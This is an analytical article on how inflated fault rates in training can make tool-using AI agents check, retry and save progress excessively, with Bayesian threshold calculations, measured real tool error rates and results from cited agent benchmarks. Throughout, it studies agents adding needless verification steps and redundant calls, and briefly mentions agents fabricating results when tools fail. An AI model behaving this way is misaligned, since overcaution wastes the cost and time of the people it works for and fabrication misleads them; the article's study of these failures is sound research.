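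With memory, the robot no longer walks slowly everywhere, and the remaining loss comes from testing floors that are almost always fine. Testing is worthwhile once about 7% of floors are slippery, whereas a robot without memory switches to the slow gait only at 30%. Training that exaggerates the share of slippery floors can therefore make a policy with memory too cautious at a smaller exaggeration, though the loss is much smaller. An agent that checks tool results too often would be making the same kind of mistake.

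In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) worked out how much memory helps in general. They modeled domain randomization over a known set of simulators, one of which matches the real world. They defined the sim-to-real gap as the best possible return in that simulator minus the trained policy's return there.

In an episode of H steps, a policy without memory can have a gap that grows in proportion to H, because it keeps making the same mistake. With memory and a finite set of simulators, the gap grows at most in proportion to √H, apart from a logarithmic factor. At that rate, an episode four times as long has about twice the total gap and half the gap per step. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in the outcome of at least one action, the gap grows only like a power of log H, because the policy can identify its world early and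 act almost optimally from then on.

These results require that the policy can recover from its mistakes. If a robot breaks a leg while testing the floor, for example, it learns too late what kind of floor it is on. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited expected number of steps. They show that without this assumption, the gap can again be proportional to H, even if the policy has memory.

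Their proof also shows why it matters how often realistic conditions appear in training. Suppose some careful policy, which first tests and then acts, loses at most C in every simulator. The trained policy has the best average return, so its own average loss is also at most C. Losses cannot be negative, so the loss in the real world, multiplied by the real world's share of training ν, cannot exceed C either. Therefore

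gap ≤ C / ν.

If realistic conditions make up 5% of training, the trained policy could lose up to 20 times as much as the careful one. For continuous parameters such as friction, ν is the share of training close to reality, and the bound gains a small term for the remaining difference. Doubling the width of one uniform range halves the share of draws near the real value. Doubling all ten of the ranges that Tan and colleagues used for the Minitaur would divide the share by about a thousand. The bound is an upper limit, and the actual loss may grow much less.

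### How the training distribution becomes a prior

Even a policy with memory needs evidence before it changes its behavior, and Ortega and colleagues show that training implicitly determines how much. Of all the training episodes that began exactly like the present one, some share took place on slippery floors. The policy that does best on average treats that share as the probability that the present floor is slippery. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence, gives the same number if the prior is the training distribution, but the policy never needs to do the calculation explicitly.

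Suppose a careful step slips 60% of the time on a slippery floor and 10% of the time on a grippy one. The table shows the probability that the floor is slippery under the true prior and the inflated one.

| Evidence so far | 5% of floors slippery | 50% of floors slippery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% |
| One slip | 24% | 86% |
| One clean step | 2% | 31% |
| Two clean steps | 1% | 16% |

If the robot walks fast whenever this probability is below 30%, then under the true prior it walks fast from the start and continues to do so after one slip. Under the inflated prior, it waits for two clean steps before speeding up, and a slip on the first step keeps it slow for longer.

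An agent trained with memory to maximize average return is overcautious only because it learned the wrong odds, not because it dislikes risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that such agents are neutral toward risk and act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds.

Small neural networks do learn such priors. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on 20-step episodes of ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payoffs. They picked tasks for which they could calculate the best possible Bayesian behavior, and the trained networks' behavior was almost indistinguishable from it.

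*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) extended this to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The networks predicted sequences of 256 zeros and ones in which the probability of a one changed at hidden moments. On sequences like those in training, the best networks of nearly every type matched exact Bayesian methods. The researchers then changed how the hidden moments were distributed. Networks trained on one of the two original distributions performed very much like the exact Bayesian method built for that distribution, which means they kept using their training prior where it was wrong.

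### How long a wrong prior matters

Enough evidence eventually corrects a wrong prior, provided the prior gives the truth some probability. A bad start therefore reduces the average reward per step only slightly over a very long episode, but a short episode may end before the policy has adjusted.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, put a limit on the cost. They studied Thompson sampling, an algorithm that repeatedly draws one possibility from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. When average rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, using the wrong prior changes the total expected reward over H steps by at most

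2H²ε,

where ε is the total variation distance between the two priors, meaning the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. The limit contains H² because a wrong belief can change every action, and each changed action changes what the algorithm learns next. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which the loss really is of this size, so no general result could do much better.

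The limit is of little use for badly inflated priors. Total reward over ten steps cannot exceed 10, so the formula is informative only if ε is below 0.05. Between a prior of 5% slippery floors and one of 50%, ε is 0.45, and the formula gives 90. The formula supports the claim that a slightly wrong prior does limited harm in a short episode, but it doesn't show how much harm a very wrong one does.

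Even that claim depends on the algorithm. Simchowitz and colleagues describe one that always picks a certain option if its prior gives that option any chance of being best. Raising that chance from zero to slightly above zero can then change every action. Training for the worst case is sensitive in the same way, since adding one very rare condition can change the whole policy.

Caution can also keep the robot from getting the evidence it needs to correct a wrong prior. If it never slips on either floor while walking slowly, it learns nothing about friction, and its prior can stay wrong for the whole episode.

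### If training falls short of the optimum

The main objection to applying this theory is that all of it describes perfectly trained policies. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best policy for the randomized simulators. Ortega and colleagues call their own version of this assumption "very strong". Mikulik and colleagues add that the network must also be able to represent the best policy, and that either condition may fail in more complex tasks. Even in Half Cheetah, a fairly simple task, training missed a much better policy.

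The limits on what any policy can achieve hold without the assumption. Genewein and colleagues prove that a model without memory cannot in general match the Bayesian predictor, however large or well trained it is. The two-floor calculation also holds in part. When half of the training floors are slippery, the slow gait earns more reward than the fast one, so training pushes the policy toward the slow gait, though an imperfect training run might not reach it.

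The limit on the gap survives in a weaker form. If the trained policy's average return falls short of the careful policy's by η, the same argument gives

gap ≤ (C + η) / ν.

An engineer who watches only the training average might therefore miss a large loss in reality. If realistic conditions make up 5% of training, a policy could lose 20 meters per episode in them while its training average fell by only 1 meter.

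The case is weakest when extended from these small networks to language-model agents. The networks started from random weights and trained on one narrow family of tasks until they were nearly optimal. A language model starts its fault training with habits from earlier training, and the fault training may end long before those habits have fully adjusted, so the model's behavior could reflect only part of an inflated fault rate.

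Better training would not necessarily help. For one of the two distributions that Genewein and colleagues trained on, the networks closest to the Bayesian optimum seemed to perform worst when the distribution changed. Less well-trained networks were slightly more robust than the exact Bayesian method. If language models behave the same way, more thorough training on inflated fault rates would make them more miscalibrated for real tools.

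## What counts as an inflated fault rate

Most developers' injected fault rates are higher than the error rates of real tools. For visible errors, the injected rate is usually two to thirteen times the real one. Nobody appears to have measured how often real tools return silent faults, so the inflation for those is unknown. A few real services fail more often than even the harshest training environment.

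### Rates per call and per episode

If each call fails independently with probability p, the probability that an episode of n calls contains at least one fault is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a rate of 0.5% per call, a task of 40 calls has about an 18% chance of at least one fault. A designer who wants faults in half of all episodes needs a rate of 6.7% per call if each episode has ten calls, but only 1.7% if each has 40.

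Training can therefore have an inflated fault rate per call without having an inflated share of episodes with faults, or the reverse. Suppose that 0.5% of real calls fail and real tasks take 40 calls. Training on five-call tasks with a 2% fault rate quadruples the rate per call, but only about 10% of training episodes contain a fault, compared with 18% of real ones. The reverse can happen when training tasks are longer than real ones. If training tasks take 40 calls and half of the episodes contain one fault, the rate is 1.25% per call. If real tasks take five calls and 2% of calls fail, the training rate per call is too low, even though the share of episodes with a fault is about five times the real share.

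The fault rate per call matters when an agent decides whether to check the result it has just received. The rate per episode matters for decisions it makes once per task, such as whether to review all its work before submitting it.

The formula assumes faults are independent, but real faults often cluster. If a service is down 1% of the time and otherwise works perfectly, about 1% of short tasks run into an outage, no matter how many calls they make. The formula would give 33% for a 40-call task.

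Automatic retries lower the fault rate that an agent encounters. *Same Error, Different Recovery* lists several software components that retry failed tool calls, including one for the agent framework LangChain. If each call has an independent 5% chance of failing and the software retries each failure once, the agent gets an error on 0.25% of its calls.

### The right rate with the wrong faults

Even if the overall fault rate is right, the faults can be of the wrong type, last too long or not long enough, do too much or too little damage, or affect the wrong tools.

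In *Bench2Robust*, a tool never has more than two random faults in a row, so a third attempt always works unless the environment has blocked that tool for the whole episode. In the last phase of training, the environment blocks one of several routes to the goal in 45% of scenarios and every route in 25%. If tool failures make far fewer than a quarter of real tasks impossible, that 25% is inflated, whatever the rate of timeouts.

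The same faults are too mild in one respect. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues note that a real request can fail after part of its work has gone through, which they do not simulate. Retrying a payment after a timeout is therefore safer in their environment than in a real shop.

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately erred toward making faults too severe. They took common and damaging fault types from logs of real interactions between users and agents, so the types may be realistic. But they then tuned the instructions of the language model that writes the faults to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while leaving each task solvable, so the severity is close to the worst they could find.

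How faults are spread across tools also changes what an agent should learn. Suppose nine tools in ten fail on 1% of calls and the tenth fails on half of them. The average rate is 5.9%. After one failure, the chance that the same tool fails again is 43%, so switching to another tool makes sense. If every tool fails independently on 5.9% of calls, the chance after a failure is still 5.9%, and the agent should retry the same tool. *Bench2Robust* uses the second kind of distribution, with the same rates for every tool.

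### Rates in training and testing

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the lowest rates, in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They trained agents on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark with six search tools, and replaced 0 to 10% of tool results with a message that the tool was unavailable. The Gaia2 benchmark in *ARE* (2025), a platform for simulated agent environments, has a default failure probability of 10%, along with ten random events a minute, such as new emails. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests assistants at failure rates of 10%, 20% and 40%.

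The last column of the table converts these rates to episodes of ten calls, a typical length. The example solutions that Wu and colleagues used for training averaged 9.2 calls, and the reference solutions in *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs on live servers, averaged 9.8.

| Study | Use | How often tools fail | Ten-call episodes with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
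| Wu and colleagues | Training | 0–10% of calls | 0–65% |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues | Training and testing | 40% of calls (26% explicit, 14% silent), at most five random faults per episode | 99% |
| Chen, Cai and colleagues | Training | Frequency rises as the agent improves; at most half of attempts contain disturbances | At most 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Testing | First call always fails, with an explicit error | 100% |
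| *ARE* (Gaia2) | Testing | 10% of calls | 65% |
| *Proactive Agent Research Environment* | Testing | 10%, 20% or 40% of calls | 65%, 89% or 99% |
| Wang and colleagues | Testing | Tuned for difficulty | – |

The 40% fault rate in *Bench2Robust* is higher than the average rate the agent trains on. Eight of the 16 attempts at each task have no injected faults, which halves the average to 20%. A cap of five random faults per attempt lowers it further in long attempts. If an attempt uses all 25 permitted steps for tool calls, at most 20% of them can have random faults, or 10% after averaging with the clean attempts.

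None of these rates is an estimate of how often real tools fail. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues state this about theirs. Chen, Cai and colleagues increase the faults whenever the agent's success rate on disturbed attempts comes within five percentage points of its rate on clean ones, so the agent's progress determines the fault rate. Zhou and colleagues traced every error type they inject to a bug report or a published study, which shows that such errors happen but not how often.

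### Measured error rates of real tools

Few published measurements give a fault rate per tool call, and most of those that do count the agent's mistakes along with the tool's failures. For example, an agent that passes an empty argument will get an error from a working tool. Such errors become rarer as agents improve, but randomly injected faults occur no matter how well the agent writes its calls.

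The table draws on three sources. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* analyzes records from more than a thousand customers of the company's monitoring software. Pipeworx's *How we cut our MCP gateway's error rate from 28% to 7%* describes the logs of a small service that connects agents to 295 data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools on a server. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests agents on investment-banking work and counts a call as failed if its output indicates an error.

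| Source | Calls counted | Share that failed | Are the caller's own mistakes included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog, February 2026 | Calls to language models | 5% | Yes, invalid requests count |
| Datadog, March 2026 | Calls to language models | 2% | Yes, invalid requests count |
| Pipeworx, before repairs | 1,579 tool calls in a week | 27.6% | Yes, many |
| Pipeworx, after repairs | 101 tool calls in a day | 6.9% | Yes, all seven errors were bad or unauthorized requests |
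| *BankerToolBench* | Terminal commands | 11.0% | Yes, the agent writes the commands |
| *BankerToolBench* | Searches of US company filings | 5.2% | Yes |
| *BankerToolBench* | File operations | 0.3% | Yes |

Datadog's sample is by far the largest, but it covers calls to the models themselves, so it is only a proxy for tools that run on commercial services. Rate-limit errors fell from about 3% of all calls in February to about 0.6% in March, and their share of all errors fell from 60% to almost a third.

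The Pipeworx log shows how much an agent's own mistakes can affect the fault rate. Agents asked an English dictionary to define "Faraday law" and a US weather service for the forecast in Tokyo, and both were logged as errors. Other failures were real, such as when OpenAlex, a database of research papers, rejected 71 of 92 calls because of rate limits. Those rejections alone were 4.5% of all calls that week. After the repairs, six of the seven remaining errors came from agents without authorization for a service, and one came from a request for a code repository that did not exist. None of the 101 calls failed because of the tool, although a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of tool faults of up to about 3%.

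The low rate for file operations in *BankerToolBench* includes mistakes by the agent, so the tool's own failure rate must be 0.3% or less. The 5.2% rate for company filings is harder to interpret because the searches require a series of identification numbers that agents often get wrong.

Benchmarks on live servers mostly do not record how often calls fail. Bandi and colleagues ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks with 36 MCP servers, but they classified failed tasks, not failed calls. In about 10% of the roughly 6,900 failures, or about 700 of the 20,000 runs, the main cause was that the model did not recover from an error. At least 3.5% of runs therefore contained an error, and the share could be much higher because this count omits errors that the model recovered from.

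Other benchmarks combine errors with different causes. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) groups invented tool names with errors during execution. The causes of failed calls in *MCPToolBench++* (2025) include empty parameters, a missing browser, and a search service that refused the request. *LiveClawBench* (2026) searches tool outputs for error keywords and calls the resulting rate a lower bound, because the search misses results with wrong content.

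### Servers that never work

Many servers listed in public MCP directories do not work. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that 76 of 179 listed servers were reachable. The reachable share was 69% in the official registry and 37% in a sample from Smithery, a commercial directory. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified only 43% of the server entries in one directory and 26% in another as valid.

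These figures are shares of listings and are a poor guide to the calls agents make, because most developers connect an agent only to servers they have seen working. They matter more for an agent that picks servers from a directory by itself. Such an agent would encounter persistent faults far more often than timeouts.

Reported bugs also tend to be persistent. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), three categories concerning configuration and server settings contain 88% of the faults, and a wrong setting usually stays wrong until someone corrects it. Bug reports probably overrepresent persistent faults, though, since few people would report a timeout that cleared on the second attempt.

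### Silent faults

The closest thing to a measurement of silent faults is an audit of scientific tools, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026). In a typical silent fault, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records with no notice that the rest are missing. The researchers used a language model to look for likely problems in the tools' documentation and code, wrote queries to trigger them, and checked the results by hand. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases across 15 tools.

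That is 46% of cases, but it isn't a rate per call, because Singh and colleagues chose cases where they already suspected a fault. An ordinary query might rarely trigger one. The queries had complete, valid inputs, so malformed calls explain little of this figure, though in a few cases the agent misread a correct result.

Missing data or fields were the most common problem in the audit, with 38 occurrences, followed by faulty searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. Of the 91 failures, 77 arose in the database's public interface or in the code that connects it to the agent. Calling the tool again would normally give the same incomplete answer, whereas in *Bench2Robust* it would usually give a different one. One of the three silent faults in *Bench2Robust* also removes data, but the other two replace current values with old ones or change numbers by 10 to 25 percent. An agent trained on those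 faults could learn that a second call exposes a bad result, which would rarely help with the failures in the audit.

### How large the inflation is

The best available comparison for visible errors is Datadog's rate of 2% to 5%. The 10% used by Wu and colleagues, and by default in Gaia2, is two to five times as high. Wu and colleagues also tried 5%, which is no higher than the error rate of language-model services in February 2026. The 26% rate of explicit faults in *Bench2Robust* is about five to thirteen times the Datadog figures, or roughly three to seven times when clean attempts are included in the average. For a tool as reliable as the file operations in *BankerToolBench*, 26% is more than 80 times the real rate.

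The inflation also varies by type of error. *Bench2Robust* injects rate-limit errors on 5% of calls, or 2.5% when clean attempts are included. Datadog's customers exceeded rate limits on about 3% of calls in February, so an agent that relies on a heavily used service may encounter these errors about as often in use as in training.

A high fault rate is realistic for some services, and during an outage it can reach 100%. Before its repairs, Pipeworx's gateway had an overall error rate about equal to the rate of explicit faults in *Bench2Robust*, and OpenAlex refused 77% of the gateway's calls. But nine sources accounted for 68% of Pipeworx's errors and only 27% of its calls. On the others the error rate was 12%, including the agents' own mistakes. An agent that expects every tool to fail as often as the worst ones would greatly overestimate the chance of failure on most of its calls.

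## When checking and retrying become excessive

A check is excessive if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits on average at the real fault rate. An inflated fault rate in training causes excessive checks only when the real rate is too low to justify checking and the agent behaves as if it were high enough. This is mainly a risk with silent faults, since an agent can wait for explicit ones to appear. Excessive retrying comes instead from a wrong belief about whether failures last.

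### The checking threshold

Suppose a tool returns a normal-looking result. Let p be the probability that the result is silently wrong, c the cost of a check, d the probability that the check catches an error, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. A check prevents an average loss of p·d·L, so it is worth making only if

p·d·L > c.

If a check catches 80% of errors and an uncaught error is 50 times as bad as the effort of checking, the check is worthwhile only when the probability of an error, p, is above 1/(0.8 × 50), or 2.5%.

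| Real rate of silent faults | Average saving per check | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 2 | +1 |
| 40% | 16 | +15 |

An agent that behaves as if p were 40% checks every call. If the real rate is 0.5%, it loses 0.8 per check, or 32 over a task of 40 calls. If the real rate is 5%, the same inflated belief does no harm, because an agent with the correct belief would also check every call. The size of the inflation is a poor guide to the harm. The threshold for checking also depends on the stakes. It falls to 0.25% if an uncaught error causes a loss of 500 and rises to 25% if the loss is 5.

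*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives a similar rule for agents that pass work to one another, but adds a factor for the agent's own mistakes. Catching a bad input doesn't help if the agent would have gotten the next step wrong anyway. If the agent gets that step wrong 20% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 2.5% to 3.1%.

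Their rule also compares checks of different strength by weighing the stronger check's extra cost against the extra errors it catches. Suppose a quick check costs 0.2 and catches half of all errors, a thorough one costs 2 and catches 90%, and each caught error saves 50. At a fault rate of 5%, the thorough check saves 2.25 on average, for a net gain of 0.25. The quick check's net gain is 1.05, so the thorough check is excessive even though it saves more than it costs. The thorough check becomes the better choice only when the fault rate exceeds 9%.

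Expecting more faults does not always justify more checking. In Anand and Singh's model, one check relies on a tool that may itself have degraded. The more likely it is that the tool has degraded, the fewer faults the check catches, and if the alternatives are too burdensome, the best policy is to stop checking. They tested these results only in simulations of their own model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that a check also has no value if it cannot change what the agent does next. If an agent would send the same report whatever it found, it should not use a call to check.

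### The second and third check

A check that finds nothing wrong is evidence that the result is right. If each check independently catches 80% of errors and never raises a false alarm, every clean check cuts the odds of an error to a fifth. Suppose an agent should stop checking once it estimates the chance of an error at below 2.5%. If its initial estimate is 5%, one clean check lowers it to 1%, and the agent should stop. If its initial estimate is 40%, clean checks lower it to 12%, then 2.6%, then 0.5%, so the agent checks three times.

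An agent that overestimates the fault rate can therefore waste effort on extra checks even when the real rate justifies the first. At a real rate of 5%, the second check saves 0.4 and the third saves less than 0.1, but each costs 1. Repeating a check can save even less, because checks are often not independent. If a database always leaves out the same records, running the same query again won't find them.

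*CARE-PO* (2026), a study of redundant tool calls, counts a call as over-verification if the agent keeps confirming the same fact after it has enough information to finish the task.

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, measured what such calls cost. They had a language model rate 2,801 records of coding agents' reasoning for redundant checks, without telling it which prompt each agent had received. Runs with the most redundant checking had a median cost 18 times that of runs with none, and they succeeded no more often. Some of that gap may be because runs that go badly are longer and contain more checks. In a controlled comparison, which avoids this problem, agents whose prompt demanded unusual certainty made a median of 1.75 extra tool calls after the tests had already passed, without solving more tasks.

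The cost of 1 in the example may be too low for checks that use a second language model. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that one such check made a step take up to 29 times as long and cost up to 53 times as much.

### How a wrong prior distorts evidence

An agent's prior probability of error also affects how it reads an odd result. Suppose a price well above last week's is five times as likely to appear in a wrong result as in a right one. Under Bayes' rule, seeing such a price multiplies the odds of an error by five, which raises a prior of 40% to 77% but a prior of 0.5% to only 2.45%.

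The agent with the inflated prior now treats the result as probably wrong and may discard it or look for another source. If the real rate is 0.5%, the result is right more than 97% of the time and, given the costs above, not quite worth checking. A feature six times as likely in a wrong result as in a right one would raise the probability of an error to 2.9%, enough to justify a check. A well-calibrated agent therefore still responds to evidence, but it needs slightly more before it checks.

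### How quickly experience corrects the belief

How long an inflated belief lasts depends on both the average fault rate in training and how much that rate varied between episodes. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this variation, because its two parameters act like counts of faults and clean calls that the agent has already seen. Under a Beta(4, 6) prior, the expected fault rate starts at 4/10 and falls to 4/(10 + n) after n clean calls. An ideal agent needs to remember only the two counts, and the small networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on such tasks encoded equivalent information in their memory.

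The table compares three priors with the same average, assuming training made the policy behave as if the distribution of training rates were its prior.

| Fault rates in training | Average | Episodes with a rate below 2.5% | Verified clean calls before the expected rate falls below 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 6) | 40% | About 1 in 22,000 | 151 |
| Beta(0.2, 0.3) | 40% | 31% | 8 |
| Exactly 40% in every episode | 40% | None | No number is enough |

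Under Beta(0.2, 0.3), most episodes have either very reliable tools or very unreliable ones, so the agent can tell from a few clean calls which kind of episode it is in. Under Beta(4, 6), reliable tools are so rare that the agent attributes a clean run to luck. After ten verified clean calls, it still expects a fault rate of 20%. If every episode had a fault rate of exactly 40%, the agent would still expect a 40% chance of a fault on the next call after any clean run.

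The agent has to verify the calls, because a silent fault looks like a clean call until it is checked. At a real fault rate of 0.5%, the 151 checks lose about 120 in total. The agent will also probably find at least one real fault during these checks, and each fault adds 40 to the number of verified calls it needs under either Beta prior.

Not all early checks are mistakes, however, because the agent also learns from them how reliable the tool is, which helps it decide whether to check later results. Anand and Singh show that weighing only a check's immediate benefits and drawbacks is exactly right if the check affects neither later errors nor later information. An agent unsure of the fault rate can reasonably check a few results at the start of a long task, even when no single check's immediate benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

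Language models appear to update in roughly this way on very simple problems. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models sequences of coin flips and measured the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip. All the models started biased toward heads. Their estimates then moved much as Bayes' rule predicts, except that older flips counted for less.

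That fading of old evidence would change the numbers in the table. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model that discounted past evidence most slowly, multiplied its weight by about 0.91 at each flip. If an agent's prior faded at the same rate, the agent would need 29 verified clean calls to get from Beta(4, 6) to below 2.5%, instead of 151. But a single fault at that point would raise its expected fault rate to about 11%, and it would need another 16 clean calls to get back below 2.5%. Model size also seems to matter. In *BayesBench* (2026), which also uses coin flips, smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved too far toward 0 or 100%. A large model might therefore decide too early that a tool never fails.

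The last row of the table assumes a policy that fits its training distribution perfectly, but real networks can do better than such a policy outside that distribution. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear function from examples. They represented each function as a direction and trained on only some directions. When the training directions were all less than about 120 degrees from a fixed one, the networks failed on the others. With a wider range, they did well on every direction, including those left out of training. An ideal Bayesian method with the training distribution as its prior could not do this, because it gives the omitted directions zero probability.

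The number of training tasks has a similar effect. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if no others existed, while those trained on thousands could learn new ones. Neither study tested fault rates, but both suggest that training at a fixed fault rate is the worst choice for an agent that will have to adapt.

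An agent may also check too much without weighing probabilities. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a model data files whose format it could guess from the file name. The model could test parts of the format first or run its code straight away, and the researchers varied the penalty for each option. After reinforcement learning, the model tested something before its first attempt in every task, even when the penalty for running the code was small. When the researchers gave it estimated probabilities for each format, its choices varied with the penalties, and training it with those estimates raised its reward by 3.5%. Clean calls would not correct a fixed habit like this, because it does not depend on a belief about faults.

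### Explicit faults are a weaker reason for worry

The main objection to predicting excessive checking is that most injected faults are visible, so an agent can learn to react only when one appears. If a normal-looking result is always right, p is zero and no check is worth making, even if 40% of training calls failed visibly. This is a good objection, and it limits the prediction mainly to training that includes silent faults.

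It does not cover precautions that an agent has to take before a fault happens. Saving progress is one example. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for a task of n steps in which the agent verifies and saves its work every k steps and redoes the whole segment if it finds an error. If each step fails with probability ε and each save costs as much as s steps, the average total cost is

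(n/k)(k + s)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ.

For a task of 42 steps with s equal to 1, saving every 14 steps is best when the failure rate is 0.5%, and the task then takes the equivalent of 48 steps on average. At a failure rate of 40%, saving after every step is best. An agent that still saves after every step when the real rate is 0.5% uses the equivalent of 84 steps, about 75% more than it needs to. The formula assumes that the agent discovers errors only when it saves. An agent would notice a crash that wipes out unsaved work sooner, but such crashes create the same reason to save often.

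Explicit faults can also affect what an agent believes about silent ones if the two occur together in training. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues inject explicit faults on 26% of calls and silent faults on 14%, both in the same half of the attempts. If we ignore their cap on faults and the tools they block, a perfectly trained agent would initially give a normal-looking result an 8% chance of being wrong. If it checked four results and all were right, it would give the fifth a chance below 2%, so it would stop checking.

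In training, timeouts occur only in attempts with injected faults, where 19% of normal-looking results are wrong. After a single timeout, an ideal agent would therefore assume a 19% chance that each normal-looking result is wrong for the rest of the task, and no number of clean results would lower that estimate. Outside training, tools that never return wrong data also time out, and checking their results would be wasted effort. The actual model may not have learned to behave this way. Comparing how often it checks results before and after a harmless timeout would test whether it has.

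### When to retry and when to switch

Once an explicit fault has occurred, the agent has to choose between trying the same tool again and using another. Let r be the probability that a retry works, a the cost of a retry, and b the cost of switching to a tool that certainly works. Switching at once costs b. Retrying once and then switching if necessary costs a + (1 − r)b on average. Retrying is therefore better if

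r > a/b.

If a retry carries a penalty of 1 and switching to another tool carries a penalty of 4, the agent should retry only while the chance of success is above 25%. If no other tool exists, the loss from giving up on the task takes the place of the switching penalty. That loss is usually much larger, so more retries are justified.

Excessive retrying comes from training on the wrong mix of transient and persistent faults, not from a high overall fault rate. The overall rate does not appear in the condition above, and doubling the frequency of every explicit fault in training leaves r unchanged, because r describes only what happens after a failure.

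Suppose that a transient fault clears on half of all retries and that 10% of failures in training were persistent. The first retry has a 45% chance of working. Each failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is persistent, so the chance for the next one falls to 41%, 35%, 26% and then 18%. An agent that switches when the chance falls below 25% therefore retries up to four times. If 60% of real failures are persistent, the first retry has only a 20% chance of working, and the agent should switch at once. Retrying up to four times, as it learned to do in training, raises the average loss per failure from 4 to 5.65.

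An inflated fault rate can still matter indirectly, by making the alternative look unreliable. If the agent expects each attempt with the other tool to fail 40% of the time, the expected cost of switching rises from 4 to 6.7. The threshold for retrying then drops from 25% to 15%, so the agent makes a retry it should have skipped.

An agent can often tell from the error message whether to retry, without estimating any probabilities. In the test environment of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), retries succeed half the time after a timeout, a network error or a locked database, and never after a refused permission or a "not found" message. The designers chose those rates rather than measuring them, but real error messages also give some indication of whether a retry will work. An agent that uses this information can keep retrying after timeouts without ever retrying when a file is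 missing.

An agent can also retry too little if it wrongly expects a fault to persist. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated a call after 72% of timeouts, while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B never did and abandoned tools that were working correctly.

Counting retries is not enough to identify either mistake. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports that agents called the same tool again after 21% of failures, called a different one after 57%, and made no further calls after 22%. Whether 21% is too many depends on how many of the failures were temporary and on the drawbacks of the alternatives.

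Some excessive retrying may not come from beliefs. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that kept querying a search tool after judging its results useless. The experimenters added a rule that disabled the tool after five such judgments in a row and told the agent to use a backup or answer. Averaged over six test conditions, the rule raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points for one model and by less than 2 points for the other three.

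### A payment that timed out but went through

A timeout is an explicit fault, but it doesn't show whether an action such as a payment went through. If the payment succeeded and only the reply was lost, retrying could charge the customer twice.

Let e be the probability that a timed-out payment went through and D the cost of a double charge. Checking the account before retrying is worthwhile if e·d·D > c, which is the checking threshold with e in place of p. Because e is conditional on a timeout, it can be high even if timeouts are extremely rare. Training an agent to check before repeating a payment therefore does not make it overcautious, however much the training inflated the timeout rate. The inflated rate would do harm only if the agent also began checking payments that the service had confirmed.

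*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses a stricter standard for allowing a retry. The agent needs either proof that the first request did not run or an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested the effect of checking before retrying. A Gemini Flash-Lite agent had to either activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, or record an invoice. The simulated tools sometimes timed out after starting an action, showed old data, completed only part of an action or ran into a conflicting change. In the baseline, the prompt told the agent to retry without checking. In the other condition, software around the tools checked whether the action had already succeeded and allowed one retry only if it had not.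 Retries also carried an idempotency key. Each result below comes from 25 runs.

| Task and timeout rate | Runs with a duplicated action: baseline | Runs with a duplicated action: check first | Success: baseline | Success: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, 5% | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, 20% | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, 35% | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, 5% | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
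| Invoice, 20% | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, 35% | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Success rates alone are a poor measure of excess caution. In the invoice results, checking prevented most of the duplicated actions but barely changed the success rate, so it would look wasteful by that measure.

In a separate run on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues tested checking without retrying. Success was about 80%, compared with 72% for checking and then retrying and 58% for the baseline. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from checking. The baseline was a weak comparison, though, because its instructions ruled out the sensible response.

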